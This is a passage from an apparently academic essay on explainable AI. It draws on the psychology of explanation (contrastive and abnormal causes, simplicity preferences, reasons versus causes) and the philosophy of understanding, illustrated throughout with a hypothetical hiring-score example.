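| Other people | Almost everyone trips over Linda | Almost everyone buys something there |
| Other situations | Ralph trips over almost every partner | Sally buys something at almost every supermarket |
| The past | Ralph has almost always tripped over Linda | Sally has almost always bought something there |
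| What participants concluded | Something special about Ralph and something special about Linda | Nothing special about anyone or anything |

The information follows the same pattern in both cases, so a theory that used only that information would predict the same answer for both. Participants instead drew on what they already knew. They concluded that Ralph and Linda must both be unusually clumsy, because most dancers don't trip over each other all the time. They saw nothing to explain in the purchase, because most shoppers buy something.

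Hilton concludes that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", much like van Fraassen's contrast class. When the alternative isn't stated, people tend to assume the normal case. Speakers also take account of what the listener knows. In an experiment reported in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, people explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the enquirer knew about it.

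The dancing and shopping results have another possible reading, which Hilton also discusses. Participants were never told how often *other* people trip over *other* partners. If they filled in that missing figure from experience, they could have reached their answers by ordinary statistical comparison, without a special preference for the abnormal. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, built a rival theory on comparisons of this kind. They propose that people consider a "focal set" of cases, which the context suggests, and compare how likely the effect is with and without each candidate cause:

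ΔP = P(effect | cause present) − P(effect | cause absent)

A factor that is present throughout the focal set can't make such a difference, so people treat it as an enabling condition rather than a cause. For example, oxygen is present at almost every fire, so nobody cites it as the cause. But if a fire broke out in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, oxygen could well be the cause.

The theories often agree, but "abnormal" can mean either rare or below a standard. Cheng and Novick also report Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's observation that people explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or female, although such drivers are not rare. People seem to imagine a middle-aged man as the default driver. If recruiters imagine a default applicant with an unbroken career, they may cite an employment gap even when many applicants have one.

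### Which feature would people cite for the score of 46?

Suppose 10% of applicants have an employment gap, 40% have a low test result, and the two features are unrelated. We can compare the actual rule with the rule from the last section that applies the full penalty when either feature is present.

| Scoring rule | ΔP for the gap (rare) | ΔP for the low test result (common) | Larger difference |
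|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | 40% − 0% = 40 points | 10% − 0% = 10 points | Gap |
| Either feature enough | 100% − 40% = 60 points | 100% − 10% = 90 points | Low test result |

When the model requires both features, a gap lowers the score to 46 for the 40% of people who also did badly on the test, but a low test result lowers it only for the 10% who also have a gap. The rarer feature therefore makes a difference for more people. When either feature is enough, the more common one makes a difference for more people, because the other is less likely to have lowered the score already.

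People show the same reversal when they choose which cause to cite. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a growing number of experiments find that people cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needs both causes and the normal one when either would be enough. The paper suggests that people choose as if they were advising a listener who wants to control the outcome but doesn't fully know the causal structure. This is more specific than the claim that people prefer unusual causes, which would predict that they cite the abnormal cause in both cases.

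Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's theory gives the same answer for the actual rule, but for a different reason. As *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* describes it, people test a cause by imagining a world without it, and they prefer to imagine worlds that are more normal than the real one. Because 90% of applicants have no gap and only 60% did well on the test, it is easier to imagine this applicant without the gap than with a different test result.

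So the best guess is that people would explain the score of 46 by the gap if they compare this applicant with applicants in general. The explanation changes with the comparison, as it did when the applicant asked about a friend's score. If the applicant sent the same application to another company and got an interview, both features become background conditions, and the natural explanation is the first company's scoring rule. A company that always explains rejections by an applicant's unusual features therefore never has to mention anything unusual about its rule.

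This prediction is somewhat uncertain. A low test result falls short of a standard but a gap may not, so the two senses of "abnormal" could lead people to select different features. *Plural Causes* also shows that people sometimes select more than one cause, and with only two features it would be easy to mention both.

When imagining how things might have gone differently, the applicant could focus on yet another factor. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to complete an "if only" sentence about a man who died in a car crash. In one version of the story he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. People tended to undo whichever detail was unusual. Later experiments found limits to this tendency. *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* describes a study in which readers of a story about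 an outstanding student focused on the exceptional events only when the student failed the exam, an exceptional result for that student.

People also tend to imagine changing things that were under someone's control. *Imaginative Thought* describes a story in which a friend could win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. She picks one of two sealed envelopes and gets the harder sum. Participants tended to imagine her thinking "if only" about the choice of envelope rather than the time limit or the lack of pen and paper. The paper argues that counterfactual thoughts and causal explanations both draw on imagined alternatives but use different cues to choose among them. An applicant could therefore believe that the gap caused the rejection and still think, "If only I had prepared for the test."

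### Simple explanations and impressive ones

When people judge explanations, one thing they like is a small number of causes. Pregnancy, for example, seems a better explanation of tiredness, weight gain and nausea than three separate problems. But pregnancy may also be more probable, so this preference alone doesn't show that people value simplicity for its own sake.

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) used invented diseases on an invented planet to separate an explanation's simplicity from its probability. An alien has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. The first experiment involved 48 students. Those who had to choose between these explanations had no information about how common the diseases were, and 96% of them found the single disease more satisfying.

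In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, with different figures for each of eight groups. In the most extreme group, the single disease affected 50 aliens and the other two affected 610 and 620. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens should have both of the common ones, which makes the two-disease explanation ten times as likely. More than a third of this group still preferred the single-disease explanation, as did 71% of students across all eight groups.

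The students hadn't ignored the numbers, because fewer of them chose the simple explanation as it became less likely. Lombrozo found that their choices fitted a simple formula:

odds of choosing the simple explanation ≈ 4 × (probability of the one disease ÷ probability of the two diseases together)

As a group, the students acted as if they had started out believing that the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one, and had then used the evidence more or less correctly. Someone who went by probability alone would have a ratio of 1 instead of 4. The estimate of 4 is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 6. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the preference, since 69% of the students correctly solved a separate question about joint probability.

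In a third experiment, participants watched a series of aliens being tested for each disease, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common the diseases were. Those who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. In a fourth experiment, participants set aside the preference for simplicity when the probabilities were unambiguous.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults. Their preference was strongest in cases like the alien's, where one cause competes with two to explain two independent effects. It was modest when one cause competed with two that were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and under a third arrangement people preferred the complex explanation.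 The hiring score is a single effect with two jointly sufficient causes, so we should expect people to have only a modest preference for "it was just the gap".

People can also like an explanation because of a feature that explains nothing. Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave participants short descriptions of real psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others merely restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned the brain, in words that added nothing to the logic. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the version that mentioned the brain attributed the overestimate to brain circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

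The 81 participants without training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones, but they found the bad ones much more satisfying when irrelevant neuroscience was added. The added neuroscience also influenced 22 students on a neuroscience course, but it did not make the bad explanations more satisfying to 48 experts. Emily Hopkins and colleagues later found a similar effect in other sciences when an explanation referred to a more fundamental science, so people may be attracted by apparent depth rather than by neuroscience in particular.

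None of these participants were judging AI, but it is easy to imagine an AI equivalent. A rejected applicant who is told that "the network's hidden layers produced a low activation for this application" learns only that the score was low, but this may well sound like a better explanation than "the score was low". Placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, are a similar problem.

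### Reasons and causes

Most of the experiments so far concern events such as illnesses and accidents. People explain human behaviour differently. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that they first distinguish between what somebody did intentionally and what merely happened to them. For unintentional behaviour, such as falling over, they give causes. For intentional behaviour, they have three options, which the company's rejection of the applicant can illustrate:

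| Kind of explanation | What it refers to | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The beliefs and desires behind the act | The company wanted staff who would stay, and believed this applicant would leave |
| Causal history of reasons | What lay behind those beliefs and desires | Several recent hires had left within a month |
| Enabling factor | What made it possible to carry out the intention | The company had software that could screen every application |

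Malle's evidence includes an experiment with Gale Pearce in which strangers talked in pairs for ten minutes and then answered questions about what had happened. People mostly explained their own unobservable thoughts and feelings, but focused more on observable behaviour when they explained the other person. In another study, by Matthew O'Laughlin and Malle, participants explained why many people had come to the same department store. They tended to cite background causes, such as a sale, if the people were unconnected, but were more likely to cite a desire, such as wanting to spend the day together, if the people were a group of friends. A company's hiring team also acts together, so the applicant will probably expect reasons from it.

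It is less clear what people should expect from the scoring model. People readily use the language of intentions for things that have none. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as if they had motives and personalities. Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that people will likewise expect explanations of AI systems in the terms they use for human behaviour. Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens, in *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence*, agree that people may hold AI explanations to human standards, and add that the intention we see in a machine often belongs to its designer or user.

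The philosopher Daniel Dennett says "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?" We can ask what ball bearings are round *for*, because somebody designed them that way, but we can only ask how planets *came* to be round. In the hiring case, the company chose 60 as the score needed for an interview, so we can ask what the threshold is for. If the model learned the 16-point penalty from data, nobody chose it, and we can only ask how it came about. Telling the applicant "The system thought you would leave" presents a cause as a reason and makes a pattern in the training data sound like a considered judgement.

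### Learning by explaining

People can learn something by explaining it. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a text about the human circulatory system to themselves. Ten other students read the text twice instead. The students who explained improved by 32 percentage points between a test before reading and a test afterwards, and the others improved by 22. All the students who produced many explanations formed a correct mental model of the circulatory system, while many of the other students did not. The groups were small. Students who explain a lot may also differ in other ways from those who explain little, so the comparison between explaining and rereading is better evidence than the comparison between students who explained a lot and those who explained little.

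In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Joseph Williams and Lombrozo (2010) studied how explaining affects what people discover. Participants studied eight robots of two types. Body shape, an obvious feature, correctly sorted six of the robots, while foot shape, a subtler one, sorted all eight. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the foot-shape rule than people who described the robots. Explaining seems to make people look for a pattern that covers every case.

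That can backfire when no such pattern exists. In a later study by Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder, one group explained the categories of their training examples while another thought aloud. Miller reports that the explainers did better on items that resembled the general pattern and worse on exceptions. Likewise, a hiring manager who tries to explain past scores might discover the rule about the combination, because it covers everyone, but the same effort could lead the manager to overlook any odd exceptions the model had also learned.

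In most XAI methods, the computer explains and the person receives the explanation. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) cite research in which people learned more from generating explanations than from receiving them, and they argue that XAI should aim at learning. A system could ask the manager to predict a score and explain the prediction before it showed the answer. That takes effort, and Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty note that people often ignore the explanations they already get. The exercise would suit a manager who uses the system every week better than an applicant who wants to know about one decision.

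### What Miller's review drew from this research

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences because AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argued that the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson. His review has four main conclusions for XAI:

1. Explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another.
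2. People select explanations. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and various biases affect the choice.
3. Probabilities probably don't matter much. Citing a cause works better than citing a statistical relationship.
4. Explanations are social. The explainer adapts them to what the explainee seems to believe.

The third conclusion is about probabilities that appear in an explanation, not the probability that the explanation is true. Miller's example is a student who asks why an exam got a mark of 50%. The answer that most students scored around 50% is unlikely to satisfy the student, who still wouldn't know what was wrong with this exam. Similarly, "most applicants like you score below 60" would not satisfy the rejected applicant. Lombrozo's students did take into account whether an explanation was probably true.

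Miller limits his review to everyday explanations of particular events, such as a single decision. His conclusions therefore suit the applicant better than the developer, who may need a long and complete account of how the model works.

### Explaining as joint construction

Miller describes the social side of explanation as a transfer of knowledge from an explainer to an explainee. Some researchers in linguistics, psychology and computing think this still gives the explainee too small a part. They regard explaining as co-construction, in which both people influence what gets explained, how it is explained, and what sort of understanding is enough.

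Suppose a recruiter tells the applicant that the score was low because of the employment gap and the low test result. The applicant asks whether anyone with a gap can ever get an interview. The applicant has misunderstood, so the recruiter adds that people with a gap and a good test result score 62. The applicant then asks about retaking the test, which is a different question from the one they started with. Neither of them could have written the whole explanation in advance, because the applicant's later questions depended on the earlier answers.

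Monitoring and scaffolding keep such a conversation on course. *Monitoring* means watching for signs of what the other person has understood, such as questions, hesitation or a puzzled look. *Scaffolding* means giving temporary help with something just beyond what the other person could manage alone. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks, doing less as the child becomes more capable. A recruiter might scaffold by comparing two applicants who differ only in their test results, then asking what would happen to a third.

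In joint construction, the explainer can't directly observe what the explainee understands, so the explainer estimates it from the explainee's reactions. The explainer keeps comparing this estimate with the current goal, which is what the explainee should come to understand, and chooses the next step to reduce the difference. Both the estimate and the goal change during the conversation, and the explainee helps to change them. In one-way delivery, the explainer fixes both at the start. Ordinary personalisation improves the first estimate, for instance by asking whether the user is a doctor or a patient, but may never revise it.

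Social roles also affect the exchange. Someone who asks for an explanation may feel some pressure to show that it worked, and may nod without having understood. One study found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher, so a machine may have an advantage over a human explainer.

The best-known evidence for monitoring comes from an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych in which one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But following instructions isn't the same as understanding why something happened. Researchers know much less about which signals and kinds of help matter in explanatory conversations, or how a computer could estimate M(t) reliably. For now, the evidence supports joint construction better as a description of how people talk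 than as a design for XAI.

### Should XAI give people the explanations they prefer?

This research describes what people do. Even if people prefer short, contrastive explanations that cite unusual causes, a further argument is needed to show that XAI systems should provide them.

The best argument for designers to learn how people interpret explanations is that people will follow their usual habits whether or not the designer has considered them. An applicant who is told only about the gap may assume that it set the application apart. If the explanation lists 200 features, the applicant will still focus on a few, perhaps the wrong ones. Designers who know these habits can anticipate misreadings, even if they decide not to cater to every preference.

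People's preference for an explanation is a poor guide to its accuracy. More than a third of the students in one of Lombrozo's groups chose an explanation that was a tenth as likely as the alternative, and Weisberg's participants rated bad explanations more highly when they included irrelevant neuroscience. A company that optimised its explanations for user satisfaction could end up with explanations that are simple and impressive but false.

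Experiments with AI systems also find that people can prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. Greta Warren and colleagues studied a system that predicted whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read causal explanations, which cited how much the person had drunk, and others read counterfactual explanations, which said that the person would have been under the limit if they had drunk less. Participants were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations, but both kinds improved their ability to predict the system's outputs about equally. People often overrate their own understanding, so their satisfaction is not a substitute for testing what they have learned.

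People don't always prefer short explanations, either. Miller describes a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues of a system that recommended songs. The explanations varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best mental models, though they took more effort. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Complete but less sound explanations improved their mental models more than sound but incomplete ones, but reduced trust. This fits badly with the idea that one or two causes are always enough, perhaps because these participants wanted to understand a system they would go on using.

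The objection from accuracy has more force against a preference for simplicity than against a preference for unusual causes. Preferring simplicity can lead people to accept a false explanation over a true one, while preferring unusual causes usually leads them to choose among real causes. Citing only the gap, for example, is incomplete but not false. Miller goes further and suggests that a system could keep a surrogate of itself purely for explanation. Explanations based on such a surrogate could cite convenient causes that the original system doesn't use.

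Even a choice among true causes should depend on what the explainee needs. If gaps are rare, most people would probably cite the gap, but the applicant can't fill it now. They may be able to retake the test, so the company would help them more by citing the test result, even though it is the more ordinary cause. But an applicant who suspects discrimination against people who have taken time off to care for a relative needs to hear about the gap and the rule that penalises it.

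## What does philosophy mean by understanding?

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science left understanding to psychologists, partly because people can find an explanation satisfying without learning anything from it. Carl Hempel associated understanding with a feeling, such as relief from puzzlement. This feeling doesn't show whether an explanation is good, because bad explanations can also produce it and good ones sometimes don't. As Páez recounts in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), both Hempel and Wesley Salmon regarded understanding as a by-product that psychologists could deal with once philosophers had a good theory of explanation.

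The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes how this view lost support. Michael Friedman pointed out that knowledge has a psychological side too, since knowing something requires believing it, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim argued that we want explanations because we want to understand, so a theory of explanation can't ignore understanding. Henk de Regt then distinguished understanding from the feeling of understanding and argued that a person can have either without the other. Catherine Elgin and other philosophers of knowledge argued that much of science and art aims at understanding rather than knowledge. In the last two decades, understanding has become a subject in its own right.

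### Three kinds of understanding

*Understanding-why* means understanding why one particular thing happened. *Objectual understanding* means understanding a whole subject or system, including how its parts relate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes Jonathan Kvanvig's examples, including understanding the presidency and understanding politics. *Functional understanding* means knowing how a system's outputs vary with its inputs, without knowing its inner workings.

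Psychologists use "functional" somewhat differently. In an example from Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, an alarm clock beeps because its owner wanted to wake up at that time (a functional explanation) and because a circuit has closed (a mechanistic one). Páez borrows their term and applies it to inputs and outputs, but someone can know a system's input-output patterns without knowing the purpose behind them. For example, a hiring manager could know every score the system gives without knowing what the penalty is for. In debates about XAI, the input-output sense is usually the relevant one.

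Each kind of understanding would require something different of the three people in the hiring example:

| | Applicant | Manager | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding-why | Why this application scored 46 | Why this applicant scored 46 when another with a gap scored 62 | Why the model came to penalise the combination |
| Functional understanding | Which changes to the application would raise the score | What score each of the four kinds of applicant gets | What the model does with every kind of input, including unusual ones |
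| Objectual understanding | How the score, the threshold and the company's decision fit together | How the rule, the test and the threshold work together, and when the scores are a poor guide | How the parts of the program produce the penalty, and how training put it there |

### Grasping

Somebody can believe a correct explanation of something without understanding it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines getting into a 1991 Volkswagen and finding that none of the gauges work. A mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. Grimm now has an excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the failure, but no idea how it could. Learning more true statements may not help, since a student can accept every step of a proof on the teacher's word and still not see why the theorem follows. Philosophers call what is missing in both cases *grasping*.

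Grimm suggests that grasping is an ability to answer Woodward's what-if questions. Alison Hills describes it as "cognitive control" over the relationship between a fact and the reason for it, which includes being able to draw inferences from that relationship. De Regt emphasises the ability to work with a theory, for example by making qualitative predictions without doing calculations (Brain Inspired, *BI 225 Henk De Regt*). A manager has a modest version of this ability if they can tell, without running the model, that a good test result would make up for an applicant's gap.

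Suppose the applicant has memorised the sentence "The score was 46 because of the employment gap and the low test result," and we ask what the score would have been with a good test result. The three scoring rules that share the same SHAP attributions give 62, 54 and 46, and the sentence is compatible with all three. So the applicant can't work out the answer, however carefully they think about the sentence. A second applicant has the full table of scores but can't make sense of it. Neither grasps why the score was 46, but the first needs more information and the second needs a clearer presentation.

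Not everyone explains grasping in terms of abilities. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, treats it as a direct awareness of how things are, and admits he has no theory of what that awareness consists in. He also rejects de Regt's requirement that people who understand something be able to construct an explanation of it themselves. Many of us understand the tides but couldn't work out an explanation of them from the physics of gravity. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that understanding involves abilities but argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind. Even knowing that a traffic light is red seems to require the ability to notice if it were green.

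Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, thinks "ability" is too broad a term, at least for practical understanding, which is closer to knowing how to work with something than to being able to explain it. Sharper eyesight lets people see more, but it doesn't make them understand more. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in x-rays, however, understands something that a novice with equally good eyesight does not. For Stuart, the radiologist has a *skill*, which people learn through practice and use deliberately. On this account, someone practically understands a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their own goals, and deserve credit for gaining them. Stuart adds that if grasping is also a skill, understanding-why and objectual understanding will often depend on practical understanding.

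This describes a manager who has spent a year learning which scores to overrule. But the requirement of credit is a problem for XAI, because good explanations are supposed to make understanding easy. Suppose a new manager receives the table of scores, learns it in a minute and predicts every score correctly. Stuart would call this a "deviant" kind of understanding, because it took too little effort to deserve praise. If researchers gave more credit for understanding that took more effort, they would favour confusing charts over clear ones.

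### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Philosophers have proposed several differences between understanding and knowledge. One is that understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it. We might say in a classroom that the child understands why the Earth orbits the sun, but we would expect more in an astrophysics seminar. Knowledge of a simple fact, such as the capital of Austria, doesn't seem to vary in this way.

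Understanding also seems harder to pass on than knowledge. I can give you knowledge of a train's departure time by telling you, but a teacher who explains diabetes perfectly may still leave the class confused. Telling can be enough for understanding too, if the listener has the background to use the answer. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand at once.

The most disputed difference between understanding and knowledge concerns luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader who happens to pick up an accurate history of the Comanches' dominance of the southern plains, when most other books on the subject are full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that the reader *knows* why the Comanches were dominant, because the reader could so easily have been wrong. Kvanvig thinks the reader can still *understand* why, because understanding depends on how a person fits true beliefs together,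 not on where those beliefs came from.

Grimm disagrees and argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. In his view, if the book's author made up claims that happened to be true, the reader neither knows nor understands. If the author was reliable and the reader was just lucky to choose that book, we can credit the reader with both. Grimm supports the second judgement with an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and only one book gives the right capital of Austria. Most people, when asked which child knows the capital, pick the one whose book gave Vienna. Grimm also thinks that grasping can be part of an especially rich kind of belief, so it needn't distinguish understanding from knowledge.

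Kareem Khalifa and John Greco also hold that understanding has to meet the same standards as knowledge, while Elgin, Kvanvig and Linda Zagzebski deny that it is a kind of knowledge. Hills and Duncan Pritchard take a position in between, holding that someone can gain understanding by luckily picking the one good source among many bad ones, but not by relying on a bad source that happens to be right.

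This matters for XAI because an unreliable explanation method will sometimes be right. Suppose such a method gives the rejected applicant a correct account of the scoring rule. Kvanvig could say the applicant understands the score, but Grimm would say they don't. The applicant would answer every question about the rule correctly whether or not the method was reliable, so a researcher who agrees with Grimm has to test the method as well as the applicant.

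### Can there be understanding without explanation?

Strevens ties understanding-why to explanation, holding that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Höhl also argues, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), that understanding and explanation can't be separated. Peter Lipton (2009) argued that understanding is possible without explanation. He thought understanding consists of benefits that explanations provide, such as knowledge of what caused something or of whether it had to happen, and that we can sometimes get these benefits in other ways.

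Lipton describes someone watching an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. They may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, but be unable to put this into words. Lipton concludes that they have no explanation, because an explanation must be explicit. Strevens replies that they have grasped an explanation they can't articulate. Similarly, a manager who has tried out many altered applications might come to understand the hiring system without being able to put that understanding into words. Lipton and Strevens could agree about everything this manager can do and disagree only about whether an explanation has to be stated.

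A deeper disagreement is about whether a fact that didn't cause an event can help us understand why it happened. In Lipton's example, Baker is the better boxer but has agreed to lose to Able on purpose in the tenth round. In the fifth round, Able knocks Baker out with a lucky punch. Lipton claims that knowing about the deal helps us understand why Able won, even though the deal didn't cause the victory.

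We can test this claim by asking what-if questions of a spectator who knows about the deal but not the punch. The spectator can correctly say that Able would have won without the punch, because Baker would have taken the dive. They will probably also say that Able would not have won without the deal, but the punch would presumably have landed anyway, and Able would still have won. Nor can they say why the fight ended in the fifth round. So they understand why Able was going to win one way or another, but not why the win happened as it did.

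Strevens thinks the spectator has the wrong explanation and only seems to understand. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, accepts that the spectator understands something, but points out that somebody who knew about both the deal and the punch would understand more. Khalifa believes that wherever people have understanding without an explanation, some correct explanation would give them the same understanding and more. He therefore treats explanation as the ideal of understanding rather than a requirement for it.

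Khalifa's view fits the boxing case better, because the spectator does get one important what-if question right. Strevens's view is also hard to test against examples. Another of Lipton's cases is Galileo's argument that heavy objects can't fall faster than light ones. If they did, tying a light object to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down, but also speed it up, because the two together weigh more. Strevens replies that either the intuitions behind this argument are part of the correct explanation, or the argument gives only an impression of understanding. Without an independent way to decide what counts as an explanation, one could dismiss any counterexample in this way.

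On Khalifa's view, partial information about an AI system can also increase understanding. An applicant who learns only that eye colour had no effect on the score has ruled out one explanation and understands a little more than before, though much less than somebody who knows the rule.

### Páez's case for making understanding the goal

Páez sides with Lipton and argues that XAI should aim at understanding rather than explanation. Without an account of what it means to understand a model, researchers who try to explain it have no well-defined goal. Páez also doubts that anyone can give a true causal explanation of an opaque model's outputs. He holds that understanding doesn't require complete truth, but other philosophers disagree with him on this. People also differ in what they need. Doctors and parole officers who use a model won't become computer scientists, and whether they should trust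 it depends partly on their goals and on how much risk they can accept.

If understanding is the goal, designers can use whatever helps people reach it, including examples, analogies and diagrams. Páez compares these aids to a subway map, which distorts distances but has to show the right stations and connections.

Páez then argues that understanding one output requires some objectual understanding of the model. Suppose someone has heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but knows nothing else about the subject. They can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa, because that requires knowing something about how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale, and that surrogate models are the best way to provide both.

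Functional understanding is not enough for Páez, for four reasons:

- People who change inputs and watch the outputs can form only weakly supported generalisations. True counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works.
- A model that was accurate on past data may have learned patterns that will not hold in future.
- Designers who aim at functional understanding are more likely to tailor explanations to users' preferences, which can make them too simple or biased.
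- When a model makes a harmful decision, nobody can settle who is to blame without understanding why the model made it.

Páez allows an exception when little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

A defender of functional understanding can cite an earlier passage in the same paper, where Páez describes adjusting an input and observing the effects as an obvious source of causal knowledge. He also counts the ability to put a system into a desired new state as a sign of understanding. It is hard to see why the same activity should contribute so little to understanding when the system is an AI model. A manager who runs the hiring model on all four kinds of applicant can answer every what-if question about the two features without knowing anything about the program.

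Everyday cases also support this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Grimm's view that we can understand why our eyes are watering, because we are chopping onions, without knowing how onions cause this. If understanding always required knowing the mechanism, we would understand very little. Bradford Skow has the opposite intuition about litmus paper. Someone may know that the paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but in his view they don't understand why unless they also know how acid turns it red. Such intuitions are unlikely to settle the matter.

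Páez's first reason is stronger for larger models. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million possible applications, so a manager could try only a tiny fraction of them. But surrogates also suffer from having too few observations, because researchers usually fit them to the opaque model's outputs. A surrogate that matched all four hiring scores still couldn't show people whether the program works as a decision tree or by counting features. It would only organise their functional understanding and make it easier to use. So if functional understanding is inadequate, much of what Páez recommends instead is inadequate too.

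The worry about future data is harder to answer. Suppose the model learned its penalty when new employees with a gap and a low test result often left within a month. The job has since changed, and such employees now stay as long as anyone else. The model still gives the same four scores and the manager still predicts them perfectly, but the penalty no longer serves its purpose. To discover this, somebody has to know where the penalty came from and check how long recent employees have stayed, because even a complete description of the program's parts would not reveal it.

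A regulator trying to assign blame has a similar problem. The table of scores could show that the system penalises some people with employment gaps, but not whether a programmer wrote the penalty or the model learned it from data. Functional understanding may therefore be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, and for most of the manager's routine decisions. A developer who has to repair the model, or a regulator who has to decide who is responsible for it, needs to understand more than its inputs and outputs.

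## How does psychology study and measure understanding?

Finding out whether a manager understands a hiring system well enough to overrule it requires a way to measure understanding. Researchers disagree about whether psychologists study understanding at all. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) write that experimental psychology does not study understanding and has no scientific concept of it. Speith and colleagues, however, list several psychological measures of it, such as whether people can generalise from examples or explain an everyday object with a diagram.

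Both can be roughly right, because psychologists have no agreed definition of understanding and no standard test for it, but they have spent decades studying the more specific topics of comprehension, mental models, learning and transfer. Even research on what ordinary people understand about science is similarly scattered. *The People versus Behavioral Science* finds it under labels that include "commonsense", "folk", "lay" and "everyday" knowledge. These lines of research developed separately, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. But Buschmeier and colleagues overstate their case slightly, because some psychologists do study the feeling of understanding and how people use the word.

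### Comprehension, mental models and transfer

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished three levels of text comprehension. The *surface* level is the exact wording. The *textbase* is the set of ideas that the text states. The *situation model* is the reader's picture of what the text is about, built from the text and what the reader already knew.

Suppose the applicant reads, "The score was 46 because of the employment gap and the low test result." An applicant with a good textbase can repeat in their own words that these two things led to the score. But the sentence leaves out how the two combine, and an applicant who assumes that every weakness lowers the score will have the wrong situation model. This applicant would still get full marks on a quiz about which two features the sentence mentioned.

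The best text also depends on the reader. In experiments by Danielle McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), readers who knew little about a subject learned more from a text that spelled out every connection. On questions that tested their situation model, readers who knew more did better after reading a text that left some gaps, apparently because they had to think harder to fill them.

When the thing being understood is a machine, researchers usually speak of a mental model instead. They can't observe one directly, so they infer it from people's answers. Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner (1983) studied people who pictured electric current either as water flowing through pipes or as a crowd moving through passages. Those who pictured water did better on problems about batteries, and those who pictured a crowd did better on problems about resistors, as Gentner and Gentner had predicted from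 the strengths of each picture.

A researcher could study the hiring manager in the same way by asking what an applicant with a gap and a good test result would score. The correct answer is 62. A manager who answers 54 probably thinks that each feature lowers the score by 8 points, and one who answers 46 probably thinks that either feature triggers the full penalty. Marking both answers as wrong would hide the difference between these mental models.

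Transfer means using what one has learned on a new problem. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had participants read a story about a general who splits up an army and attacks a fortress along several roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but many participants didn't use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help. So failing a transfer test doesn't prove that somebody failed to understand the original example.

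Educational psychologists have tried to put such abilities in order. Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a taxonomy of them in 1956, and David Krathwohl described a revised version in 2002. It has six levels, which might look like this for the manager:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Remembering | Recall that applicants need a score of 60 for an interview |
| Understanding | Explain the scoring rule in their own words |
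| Applying | Work out a new applicant's score |
| Analysing | Separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the test result |
| Evaluating | Judge whether the penalty is fair |
| Creating | Design a better rule |

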